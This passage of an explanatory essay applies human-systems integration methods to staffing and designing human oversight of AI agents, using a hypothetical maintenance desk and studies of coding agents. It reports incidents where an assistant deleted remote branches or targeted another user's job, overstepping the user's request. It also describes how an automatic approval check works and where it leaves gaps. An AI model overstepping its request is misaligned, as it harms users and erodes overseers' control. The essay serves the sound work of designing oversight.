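# Using human-systems integration to design human oversight of AI assistants

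## What human-systems integration is, and what overseeing an AI assistant involves

Human-systems integration (HSI) is the engineering and management process that plans for people as part of a system, from its first requirements to its retirement. Defence and aerospace engineers developed it to work out how many people a system needs, what skills and training they must have, how much work they can handle and where they are likely to make mistakes. An organisation that appoints someone to oversee an AI assistant now has to answer the same questions. The overseer is supposed to notice and stop wrong or harmful actions. Their ability to do this depends on staffing, screens, training and time, all of which the organisation can plan before the assistant goes into use.

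### Why HSI came about

*Human Systems Integration*, a reference article for systems engineers by Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, says that most engineering projects once centred on the technology and relied on training to handle the human side. The resulting machines were hard to use and maintain, and expensive to staff and train people for.

GAO's *The Army Can Better Integrate Manpower, Personnel, and Training* (1985), a review by the US Congress's auditors, gives examples. The Army underestimated how many maintainers the Black Hawk helicopter would need and had to start new recruiting once it was in service. It sent the M-1 tank to units before anyone had developed the maintenance training, so the courses would begin without a formal evaluation of their effectiveness. Such late repairs are expensive. The auditors cite studies showing that decisions in the first phase of a programme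 determine about 70 per cent of a system's lifetime cost.

The Army already knew this. It had prepared or sponsored more than fifty studies in four years, and those of 1984 repeated much of what a 1980 study had found, including that no one was in charge. It responded with the Manpower and Personnel Integration programme, or MANPRINT, which combined six subjects: human factors engineering, manpower, personnel, training, system safety and health hazards. General Max Thurman, who had asked for some of the Army's research on the problem, described the aim in words quoted in NASA's 2021 HSI handbook: "We must quit manning the equipment and start equipping the man." The Army approved the MANPRINT regulation on 21 July 1986. When GAO followed up its recommendations, it recorded that the Army had made MANPRINT a criterion for choosing among bidders on all new systems solicited after 27 June 1986,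 which gave suppliers a reason to take it into account.

The rest of the US military adopted the approach, as did other countries' forces and civilian agencies. (The British Ministry of Defence calls it Human Factors Integration.) American defence programmes must now follow DoD Instruction 5000.95, which the Department of Defense issued on 1 April 2022. It remains in force. *DoW Instructions*, the official list from the renamed Department of War, includes it with no amendments as of 31 August 2026, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records no replacement.

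The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) quotes the main duties the instruction gives programme managers. They must plan for people from the first user requirements until disposal, weigh the HSI domains against one another and document the result, and include HSI specialists in the groups that write and review programme documents. The aim is to get the best combined performance from hardware, software and people at a lower cost of ownership. None of these duties is specific to weapons. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page lists machine learning and artificial intelligence "for advanced teaming" among the areas of current work but does not mention oversight.

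### The seven domains

The subjects that HSI covers are called domains, and the Pentagon recognises seven. The definitions below are condensed from Schwartz and colleagues, and the right-hand column gives a question that each domain raises about overseeing an AI assistant.

| Domain | Subject | Question for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Manpower | The number and mix of people who operate, maintain and support the system | How many overseers does the expected volume of work need? |
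| Personnel | The aptitudes, knowledge and experience those people must have | Who is able to recognise a wrong action in this line of work? |
| Training | How people gain the necessary skills and keep them | What must overseers practise, and how often? |
| Human factors engineering | The fit between the system's design and human perception, thought and physique | What does the overseer see, and is it clear enough to act on in time? |
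| Safety and occupational health | Design features that reduce accidents, injury and illness | Which of the assistant's actions could hurt someone? |
| Force protection and survivability | Protection of people from attack and hostile environments | Could an attack put the overseer out of action? |
| Habitability | Living and working conditions | Do the surroundings allow sustained attention? |

Habitability and force protection contribute little to overseeing an AI assistant from an ordinary office, though they would matter more on a warship. Habitability covers lighting, ventilation, noise, sleeping quarters and meals, most of which an office already provides. Force protection covers chemical and nuclear threats, detection by the enemy and friendly fire, none of which the overseer faces at a desk. An attacker may well try to manipulate the assistant through the text it processes, but defending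 against that is computer security rather than the protection of people.

Manpower is the number of people a system has, and personnel is the kind of people they are, including their skills. Planners who confuse the two choose the wrong remedy. The Black Hawk was a manpower failure because the Army had too few maintainers. GAO found a personnel failure with the Multiple Launch Rocket System. The Army had not analysed what skills the launcher crew needed, so it did not know what would happen if it accepted less skilled soldiers. Similarly, doubling the number of overseers does not help an organisation if none of them can tell a sound database command from a destructive one.

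Human factors engineering is the domain outsiders most often mistake for all of HSI. Schwartz and colleagues warn against this because human factors engineering mainly covers the design of the interface, while HSI also covers who uses it and how many people are needed. A decision in one domain affects the others. If designers cut the number of approvals an assistant asks for, the organisation may need fewer overseers, but those who remain get less practice at judging its actions, so their training has to make up for it.

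### What an HSI programme delivers

The instruction asks for products that a reviewer can inspect. The main ones are:

- a management plan, which sets out who does the HSI work, when, and how the findings reach design decisions;
- a task analysis, which breaks a person's job into steps and records what information, time and skill each step takes;
- an error analysis, which works through how people could get those steps wrong and what would follow;
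- human modelling, which estimates workload or performance by calculation or simulation, often before a working system exists;
- user testing, in which representative users carry out realistic tasks while engineers measure how they do;
- a training strategy, which covers what people must learn, by what means, and how they stay proficient.

In MANPRINT's first summer, Rozmeski and Hinton (1986) described the plan's forerunner as the "cornerstone document" for identifying and addressing questions about people throughout a purchase. The other products depend heavily on the task analysis. When the Army bought new communication switches, it decided which skills their operators and maintainers needed without analysing their tasks. According to GAO, it then had to make significant changes to job specialties and training requirements late in the programme.

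NASA's handbook is the aerospace counterpart to the Pentagon's guidance. The handbook is also guidance, but NASA's procedural requirements make an HSI plan mandatory for projects, single-project programmes and programmes whose projects are tightly coupled. A small project can plan its HSI work on a reduced scale. The handbook has six domains instead of seven: human factors engineering, operations, maintainability and supportability, habitability and environment, safety, and training. It has no separate domain for manpower or personnel, because NASA does not have to staff a force as large and varied as the Pentagon's. Instead, the analysis of staffing and qualifications falls under operations. The Pentagon's division is more useful for someone who has to staff an oversight desk.

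Two of the handbook's ideas apply directly to overseeing AI assistants. The first is its distinction between automation, in which a system takes over programmed tasks from a person, and autonomy, in which a system performs tasks independently of human interaction. The same AI assistant can count as either, depending on how often its settings require a person's consent. The second is that system design and working conditions influence how often people err and how well they cope with the unexpected. The handbook's case study of the Boeing 737 MAX is titled "The Cost of Untested Assumptions About Human Performance". By that reasoning, when an overseer misses a harmful action, the cause may be bad design as much as carelessness.

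### AI assistants and agent sessions

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program that generates text in response to the text it receives. Ordinary software passes requests to the model and handles its output. In many assistants, that output can include a call to a tool, for instance to read a file, query a database or send a message. The software executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model then generates either another call or a final answer. An agent session is one run of this loop on one task.

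Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to find out why a customer received two invoices and fix the problem. The assistant might search the billing records, compare the two invoices, cancel one in the accounts system, and email the customer an apology. Searching and comparing don't change any records. Cancelling an invoice does, but someone can restore it. No one can take back the email once it is sent, so if the assistant picked the wrong invoice, the customer will already have the error in writing.

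Each of these actions passes through the surrounding software before it takes effect, which gives a person the chance to step in. That chance is smaller than it appears when a single call starts a script that performs hundreds of operations, because approving the call approves all of them.

### Forms of oversight

Under the strictest arrangement, the overseer approves each action. The software halts before each call, shows a permission prompt, and proceeds only if the overseer agrees. A session of eighty calls therefore requires eighty decisions, and each prompt shows one step without its context. A request to cancel an invoice looks the same whether or not it is the right invoice. Organisations can reduce the number of prompts with an automatic check, which is software (often another model) that allows or blocks routine actions and escalates the rest to a person for decision.

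Approving a plan replaces the many decisions with one. The assistant lists its intended steps, the overseer accepts or corrects them, and the session runs. This has the advantage of showing the overseer the whole task. But the model generates the plan before the session has produced any results, so if the billing records contain something unexpected, the session may continue with steps that no one has read.

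An overseer can also watch a session live, with a means of stopping it. The assistant keeps its speed because it does not wait for a person, but the overseer has to notice trouble without a prompt and react before the next call does damage. Auditing afterwards removes this time pressure. The reviewer reads the records of finished sessions, or a sample of them, and can see how things turned out. An audit cannot prevent harm in the session under review; it can only lead to a repair or to a change that protects later sessions.

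Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, classify oversight differently, by what the intervention is meant to change. Real-time oversight stops or corrects single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system itself, or the task and organisation around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Approvals and live watching are real-time oversight, while audits can serve the other two types. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs all three, with the duties explicitly divided among the people involved. For example, an overseer who rejects the same bad cancellation every morning is doing real-time oversight well, but the repeated error suggests that nobody is doing systemic oversight.

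### When oversight counts as effective

Gaube and colleagues' framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and draws on psychology, law and philosophy as well as computing. In its working definition, human oversight is a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms from the system's operation less likely and less severe.

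By this standard, an overseer is effective to the extent that less harm occurs with them in place than would have occurred without them. The number of prompts they have answered does not show this, and the harm that would have occurred without them is hard to observe in normal service. The definition also does not specify how much reduction is sufficient. An organisation has to decide that for each task, and a hospital will set a different threshold from a company that sends invoices.

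Gaube and colleagues describe three ways of reducing harm, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, so they need enough awareness of the situation to do so safely. In error detection, the person identifies bad behaviour in a running system and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects the erroneous outputs and leaves the sound ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. The distinction matters because overseers can also do harm by rejecting sound outputs. Someone who rejects every cancellation will stop all the wrong ones but also leave every customer with two invoices.

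Whatever the aim of oversight, the overseer must know when to act and have the power to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control. They group the conditions for success as human (knowledge and motivation), technical (the interface and its warnings) and organisational (the time and resources available). These conditions are close to the HSI domains, and HSI adds worked-out procedures for deciding how much of each a given job requires.

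### Two assumptions about the machine

Those procedures make two assumptions about the machine that are natural to people who build tanks and helicopters. The first is that engineers can find out what the machine does well and where it fails, write this down, and teach it to operators, who then know when to rely on the machine and when to take over. Error analyses and training strategies depend on this knowledge.

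The other is that the machine stays the same after testing. A test result applies to one exact configuration, the baseline, until someone deliberately modifies the equipment. Engineers can then decide what to test again. The manuals and the operators' experience stay useful for the same reason. Gaube and colleagues count the opacity of AI systems and changes in model performance over time among the prominent challenges for oversight.

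## Describing the overseer's job and dividing the work

Designing oversight starts with the task analysis, which must state exactly what the overseer does. "A person reviews the assistant's actions" is too vague because it doesn't specify what the person must read, how long that takes or what happens if they get it wrong.

### The maintenance desk

A hypothetical company uses an AI assistant to maintain its internal software. The assistant handles employees' requests, such as clearing space on a server or correcting a faulty report. It runs in 20 agent sessions for eight hours a day, and each session sends 30 actions an hour for approval to a desk staffed by overseers called approvers. The desk therefore receives 600 permission prompts an hour, or 4,800 a day, and an approver working alone would have six seconds for each. If one action in 1,000 is seriously harmful, for example because it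 deletes records that someone still needs, the desk receives 4.8 harmful actions a day, or about one every 100 minutes.

Most people who use such assistants have no separate approver. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user has to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. The desk's approvers only have to oversee, but they did not write the requests, so they may not know what the requester meant.

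### Breaking the job into steps

Hierarchical task analysis is one way to describe such a job. Stanton (2006) calls it a core approach in ergonomics, with over thirty years of continuous use. Its developers first used it in the 1960s to plan training for people who controlled processes in steel and petrochemical plants (Annett, 2003).

The analyst starts with the goal of the whole task and divides the task into smaller operations. Each operation has its own goal, a cue that starts it, an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. A plan sets out whether the operations happen in a fixed sequence, depend on circumstances, or happen at the same time. At a supermarket checkout, for instance, how the cashier enters a price depends on whether the item has a readable bar code. An analysis of that job found that cashiers needed training to identify items without bar codes more quickly.

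At the maintenance desk, letting sound actions go ahead and stopping harmful ones is a better goal than answering the prompts, which an approver could do by clicking "allow" 4,800 times. Annett advises analysts to agree on what evidence would show success and what the consequences of failure would be with everyone concerned, which here means the approvers, the requesters and the owners of the systems the assistant works on.

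The table below applies the method to one prompt.

| Step | Cue | Information and time needed | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the session and its task | A prompt arrives | The requester's own words; seconds, if they are on the screen | The approver judges the action against the wrong task |
| 2. Work out what the action will do | The task is clear | The full command, its target and any script it starts; seconds for a short command, minutes for a script | A destructive action looks routine |
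| 3. Compare the action with the request | The effect is clear | What the requester authorised and what the session has already done; longer if the request is vague | A valid command hits the wrong target |
| 4. Judge the cost of a mistake | The action goes beyond the request, or is hard to undo | Backups, other users of the system and its owner's view; minutes or more | The approver accepts a risk that belongs to the owner |
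| 5. Allow, reject or refer the action | The approver has reached a judgement | A short reason for any rejection; seconds | Harm occurs, or sound work stops |
| 6. Check the result | The action finishes | The state of the system itself, as well as the assistant's account; seconds to minutes | Damage spreads and the error recurs |

The plan is to do steps 1 to 3 in order. If the action fits the request and is easy to undo, the approver goes straight to step 5. Otherwise, the approver does step 4 before step 5. Step 6 follows any action that changes a system other people use. Meanwhile, the other 19 sessions keep sending prompts, so the approver must keep several unfinished judgements in mind.

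An analyst could divide these steps indefinitely, but Annett's rule is to stop when the probability of failure, multiplied by the severity of its consequences, is acceptably low. The analyst may have to estimate both figures. Step 1 needs no further detail if the request appears beside the prompt. Step 3 does, as some incidents suggest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from the company's records of its coding assistant, Claude Code. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). It searched the remote repository for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the assistant tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

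Both commands were technically valid, so an approver could spot the problem only by going back to the user's words. Software has trouble with this too. When Anthropic examined harmful actions that its automatic check had let through, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it. The desk can partly fix this by making requesters name the exact server, table or file they want changed, which moves some of the work of step 3 to the person who knows the answer.

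Annett also warns that analysts commonly underestimate problems with feedback. An approver sees the same "done" message after allowing a bad deletion as after allowing a good one, and it may be weeks before anyone notices the missing records. Without step 6, approvers have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Approvers may not know which cues they rely on. Annett recalls skilled machine operators who could not explain how they made a key decision. An experiment that blocked different sources of information showed that they were listening to the machinery, although the decision seemed to depend on how the product looked. Similarly, an approver may sincerely report reading every command but rely on the assistant's one-line description. The analyst can test this by hiding the description for some prompts and checking whether the decisions change.

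### Dividing the functions

Function allocation is the explicit division of tasks, authority and responsibility between people and machines. A review from Idaho National Laboratory, *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, starts with the questions of whether full automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, someone has to divide the work. An early aid was the Fitts list, which sets out what people and machines each do better.

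The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office warns against the easiest way to divide the work, which is to automate everything possible and give people the rest. The remaining tasks tend to be awkward and may not add up to a job that anyone can do well. Mitchell and colleagues connect this problem to what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operators have when they need to step in. If software at the desk cleared every ordinary command, approvers would see only the strange ones and lose their sense of what an ordinary command looks like.

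A sound allocation has to settle, for each task, who has authority, who is responsible and who is able to do it. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) defines authority as the requirement to carry out a task, and responsibility as accountability for its outcome. When one party acts and another is accountable, the accountable party has to find out what happened and perhaps intervene. A list of who carries out which task leaves out this monitoring work.

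Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They combined five divisions of authority between crews and controller with five divisions of responsibility. Whenever one party performed an action for which another was responsible, the program added a monitoring action for the responsible party. Giving the crews more authority reduced the controller's ordinary tasks, but the total load, including monitoring, depended more on who held responsibility than on who held authority. This result follows partly from the program's monitoring rule. The simulated people never made errors or reacted late, so the study shows where monitoring arises but provides little evidence of how well people do it.

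The same thing can happen at the desk. Suppose the company lets software approve all 4,800 daily actions but still holds the approvers accountable for the results. They no longer get prompts, but they have 4,800 outcomes to monitor and no time set aside for it. Much of that monitoring may not happen. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched the agents work, and those who did mostly skimmed. However, they had given their agents small tasks, which made watching seem less necessary, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company.

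According to *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014), each person or machine must be able to perform each function it is given and all of them together, including the coordination that dividing the work creates. An approver may judge any single prompt well but be unable to judge 600 an hour while consulting the owners of several systems.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with their usual coding agents and had them draw diagrams of how they supervised the agents. They identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating the written guidance that agents use in later tasks. Approving single actions is only a small part of this work. The desk can use these stages to identify the functions it must assign. The allocation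 below gives every function an owner.

| Function | Who carries it out | Who is responsible | What makes them able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the task and its limits | Requester | Requester | Knowledge of the exact systems and records involved |
| Propose and execute actions | Assistant | Desk manager | Permissions that the manager can narrow or withdraw |
| Display each action's target and effects | Desk software | Desk manager | Access to script contents and a list of live systems |
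| Approve, reject or refer an action | Approver | Approver | Technical knowledge and enough time to read |
| Accept a risk to a shared system | System owner | System owner | A way to answer while the session waits |
| Watch running sessions | Approver on a separate shift from prompts | Desk manager | A view of several actions together, and a stop button |
| Review finished work | Requester for the result, approver for side effects | Desk manager | Access to the changed system |
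| Correct the assistant or repair damage | Approver instructs; system owner restores | System owner | Working backups |
| Update standing rules and instructions | Desk manager | Desk manager | Records of recurring errors |

The assistant carries out functions, but the manager is responsible for them because a company cannot hold software to account. The manager therefore needs real control over the assistant's permissions. Monitoring sessions is a separate shift because an approver reading prompts cannot also follow 20 sessions.

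### How Claude Code divides the work

Claude Code's auto mode is a real allocation to compare with this one. The software sorts each action by what the action could do.

Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching code, never need the user's approval. Users can add their own rules to allow other actions. The assistant can also freely create and edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those changes in version control, the software that keeps a project's earlier versions. An automatic check covers everything else, including system commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project folder.

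The check is a language model that receives the user's messages and the assistant's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the assistant's own explanations so that they cannot lead it to approve something harmful. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass examines whatever the first flags. The default rules block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on sources the user has not trusted, or bypass review on systems other people share. After a block, the assistant receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

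Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August 2026. In earlier tests, auto mode's check had stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

In HSI terms, auto mode gives a machine the authority to approve actions while the user still bears the consequences. The return to manual approval also needs care because it depends on a limit on blocked actions, and a harmful action that the check allows does not count towards that limit. A session with 19 scattered blocks never reaches it. If all 20 sessions at the maintenance desk ended the day that way, the check would have stopped 380 actions without once returning control to an approver. When a session does reach the limit,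 the approver takes over in the middle of a task that has already gone wrong several times, with no recent involvement in it. The desk would have to add someone to look at blocks across all sessions, since Claude Code's tiers do not supply that function.

### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Approvers could review plans instead of single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, and that approving prompts can become a habit.

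Another explanation is that people reject plans in order to revise them. Park and colleagues found that developers kept changing a plan, often with the agent's help, until it satisfied them. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also described going back and forth over plans, asking why the agent proposed two classes or a certain folder layout. A developer who rejects a draft for this reason hasn't necessarily found anything dangerous. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little because no work has started, whereas rejecting a prompt interrupts a task under way.

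The two rates are also calculated over different sets of actions. Most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, and a rejection rate cannot show whether people reject the right ones. If approvers at the maintenance desk rejected 3 per cent of prompts, they would turn down 144 actions a day, thirty times the number of seriously harmful ones. All 4.8 seriously harmful actions could still be among the 4,656 they allowed.

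Evidence on how well people judge plans is mixed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The study varied how much people took part in planning and execution. Participation helped them repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, but it did not make their trust better match whether the outcome was right. The paper suggests that plausible plans misled them. In some tasks, people made the plan worse. The participants were everyday users working with an earlier generation of assistants, so professional approvers might do better.

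An overseer who judges a plan well has still judged only what the plan contains. Several developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and checked it instead of the work. But in the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, developers complained about agents that changed the criteria as they went or added work outside the plan.

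Revision therefore probably accounts for much of the gap, and the 39 per cent figure does not establish that people are better at catching harm in plans. The desk can collect better evidence by having approvers record whether they rejected something because it was harmful, because it misread the request, or because they preferred another method.

Plans are still worth reviewing because they can set limits on later actions. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues wrote a "change contract" before each task, listing the files the agent could change, the expected behaviour and what the agent must leave alone. An approver or software can then check each later action against the contract.

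### When nobody can list the tasks

Organisations already vary their oversight with the kind of work. Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied generative AI in eight organisations, some in regulated fields, and found three recurring arrangements. In "AI Recommendation", the system produces an output and the end user verifies it. In "AI-Supported Work", people do the core work and the AI contributes at structured checkpoints. In "AI-Led Workflows", the AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at certain gates and handle exceptions. The maintenance desk fits the third arrangement, except that it has a gate at every action.

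Ozturk and Hartzel link the choice of oversight to six characteristics of the task and argue that uniform oversight fails because tasks differ. Their framework reflects what the organisations considered workable, which is weaker evidence than a measured reduction in harm. It also assumes that the organisation knows what the task is, but an open-ended assistant can start by summarising an error log, where a user could simply verify the output, and ten minutes later propose a change to the payroll database.

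Hierarchical task analysis has the same difficulty. Annett requires the operations at each level to together cover the whole task. An analyst can meet this requirement for the approver, whose six steps stay the same whatever the assistant proposes, but not for the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. Without that list, an analyst cannot estimate how likely each action is to go wrong, which is half of Annett's stopping rule.

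The other half, the harm a failure causes, is easier to limit. The desk can allocate actions by their worst plausible consequence, whether someone can reverse them, and what the session has permission to access. This scheme also covers unfamiliar commands. Anthropic used a similar idea to grade harm in real sessions, on a scale from 0 for a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, through 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. At the desk, software could allow changes to a session's own temporary copy, an approver could decide on reversible changes to shared systems, and anything irreversible could require the system owner's agreement.

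This approach is difficult partly because the text of a command often does not reveal its consequence. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public, so the software has to look up the destination before it can classify the action. It also has to read any script that a command starts. An action should count as reversible only if someone has restored the system from its backup and knows how long that takes, since a deleted table that takes three days to recover may be a serious loss to the payroll department.

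Permissions are more dependable because they limit the damage even when every judgement about an action is wrong. If the assistant's account has no right to delete payroll records, an approver who mistakenly allows the deletion does no harm. But the desk has to verify what the assistant can do, because settings can be misleading. *AuthorityLens* (2026) compared the stated settings of several coding agents with the authority they gave in operation. In OpenCode, the "Build" and "Plan" modes had different permissions at the top level but allowed the system as a whole to do the same things. Users also loosen the limits. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some system commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. An approver would never see the actions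 such a rule covered.

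## What the overseer can see and predict

Permissions and tested backups limit the damage from a wrong approval, but someone at the maintenance desk still has to decide whether to approve a command. The prompt may show them only the command and a one-line description. Human factors engineers have methods for working out what that person needs to know and measuring whether they know it. Many of these methods come from aviation, where a crew can lose track of what the autopilot is doing even when it is working correctly.

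### Situation awareness and mental models

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force, proposed these three levels. A pilot on approach perceives that the altimeter reads 1,000 feet, understands that the aircraft is too low for its distance from the runway, and projects that it will touch down short. A crew that misreads the altimeter will probably get the other two levels wrong as well, and even a crew that reads it correctly may not realise that the aircraft is too low.

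*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) points out that what a person needs to be aware of depends on their goals and the decisions they face. For example, someone approving an AI assistant's commands needs to know whether anyone still uses the files a command would delete, but can usually ignore the server's temperature.

Projection relies on a mental model, which is a person's working idea of how a system behaves. Situation awareness changes from minute to minute, while a mental model builds up over months of training and use. Someone with a faulty model can read every instrument correctly and still predict the wrong thing. A good model includes the conditions in which the system stops being reliable, because an overseer who doesn't know them can't tell when to take over.

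*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) cites Bainbridge's warning that automation tends to weaken this awareness, and Endsley's argument that the most reliable automation weakens it most. People are also most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision. At the maintenance desk, the rare harmful action appears in the same kind of prompt as the other actions.

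### From goals to display requirements

Engineers turn these ideas into a display through goal-directed task analysis. Whereas hierarchical task analysis gave the approver's steps, this method starts from the approver's goals. It lists the decisions each goal requires, then what the approver must perceive, understand and project to make each decision. The analyst interviews experienced people and asks what they would ideally want to know, whether or not any existing screen shows it.

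Suppose an employee writes to the assistant, "The reporting server is full, please clear some space." The assistant lists the largest folders and proposes to delete one called "exports_old", describing the action as "Remove outdated export files". But a scheduled program reads that folder every Friday to prepare a payroll report, and there is no backup. The approver's goal is to let the clean-up go ahead without losing anything someone needs, which leads to the following requirements.

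| What the approver must know | Level | What the display must show | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which folder the command deletes, and on which server | Perception | The full location, beside the requester's own words | The command and the original request |
| Whether anyone still uses the files | Comprehension | When a program or person last read them | The server's access records |
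| Whether the company could get them back | Comprehension | The latest backup that someone has successfully restored | The backup system |
| What will stop working without them | Projection | Scheduled programs that read the folder | The scheduling software |
| What the session will probably do next | Projection | Its earlier actions and the rest of its plan | The desk's action log and the assistant |

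An approver with this display could see that "outdated" is wrong. With the ordinary prompt, which shows the command and the assistant's description, they would have to guess from the folder's name. Only the last row needs anything the assistant wrote.

### Freezing the screen and asking

An overseer can miss facts that are on the display. Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in the 1980s to test whether operators take in what they are shown. An operator works through a realistic simulation. The evaluators freeze it at moments the operator cannot anticipate, blank the screens and ask questions from the goal-directed task analysis, covering all three levels of situation awareness. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record of what was true at that moment.

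The desk could do this with recorded sessions. When the screen goes blank just after the prompt about "exports_old", the approver has to answer questions such as:

- Which server will the command affect?
- Has any program read the folder in the past week?
- What will happen on Friday if you allow the command?

The remedy for a wrong answer depends on the level at which it occurs. An approver who names the wrong server probably had too little time or a poor display. One who knows that a program reads the folder, but not that Friday's payroll report will fail, needs to learn how the company's systems depend on one another, or needs a screen that shows the connection.

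SAGAT's freeze interrupts the work, and its questions test memory, even though an approver who can look up a backup date in a second has no reason to remember it. Some evaluators therefore leave the screens on and time how long people take to answer. Others ask operators to rate their own awareness. This is easy to do, but people who have missed something usually don't know they missed it. Military testers have no single standard method, and a desk would benefit from combining a freeze test with timed questions.

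Evaluators can test the approver's mental model more directly by stopping a session just before the next tool call and asking the approver to predict it. This is easier to do than in an aircraft simulator because the software already halts at that point. A language model can produce different actions from identical input, so evaluators can rerun the session several times from the same point, on a copy of the company's systems, and compare the prediction with the whole range of results.

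### Can an overseer learn where the model fails?

A pilot can learn to predict when an aircraft will stall. The wing loses much of its lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the speed at which this happens rises with the square root of the load on the wing. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees, the wing has to carry twice the aircraft's weight, so a light aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in straight flight will stall at about 71 knots. Because the stalling speed changes smoothly with the load, engineers can test a few points and chart the values in between. Pilots can then learn the chart and practise stalls at a safe height.

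Nobody can draw a comparable chart for a language model. The model's next action depends on its version, its settings and all the text it receives, including the request, the files it has read, tool results and instructions from much earlier in the session. A small change to that text can turn a sound action into a harmful one. Passing tests on two similar requests therefore gives only weak assurance that the model will handle a third request that seems to lie between them.

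Even close observers can get the direction of an effect wrong. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. The team compared minimal prompts, which gave the goal, the data and the desired output, with maximal prompts, which also supplied intermediate steps and helper code. The lead researcher expected the agent to explore more, and so write more, with the minimal prompt. In one small experiment, it wrote more with the maximal prompt and did slightly better. Unlike a pilot who understands a wing's stall chart, the team also had to ask whether the agent would succeed again with the same prompt or with a different phrasing of the task.

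Permissions still set fixed limits, whatever the input. The desk can also record how often a particular version of the assistant fails at each kind of task. These failure rates help approvers decide which tasks to check most closely, but they are averages. If 2 per cent of clean-up requests go wrong, approvers can't tell from that rate which ones will, and an update may change the rate.

Evaluators can still measure how well people predict what the model will do, since this requires no theory of why it fails. Suppose they pick 100 pauses, and at 20 of them the session is about to go beyond the request. At each of the 100 pauses, the approver states the probability that this will happen. The evaluators square the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) and average the results. This average is the Brier score, and lower is better.

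| How the approver answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0² | 0.20 |
| 20% every time | 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² | 0.16 |
| 70% for the sessions that go too far, 10% for the others | 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.1² | 0.026 |

An approver has to score better than 0.16 to show that they can tell one session from another, because anyone who knows the overall rate can get that score. The evaluators should deliberately include many bad cases, because on an ordinary day someone who predicted that no action would be seriously harmful would be right about 4,795 times out of 4,800 without learning anything about the assistant.

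In HSI terms, the training strategy can no longer include a chart of safe conditions, but it can still include an examination. A good score applies only to the kinds of session in the test, so it doesn't guarantee that an approver will recognise a failure that nobody has seen yet.

### More text than anyone can read

Overseers also have to keep up with how fast assistants write. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used coding agents for their daily work. The median writing speed was 46.8 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with wide variation. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about four a second.

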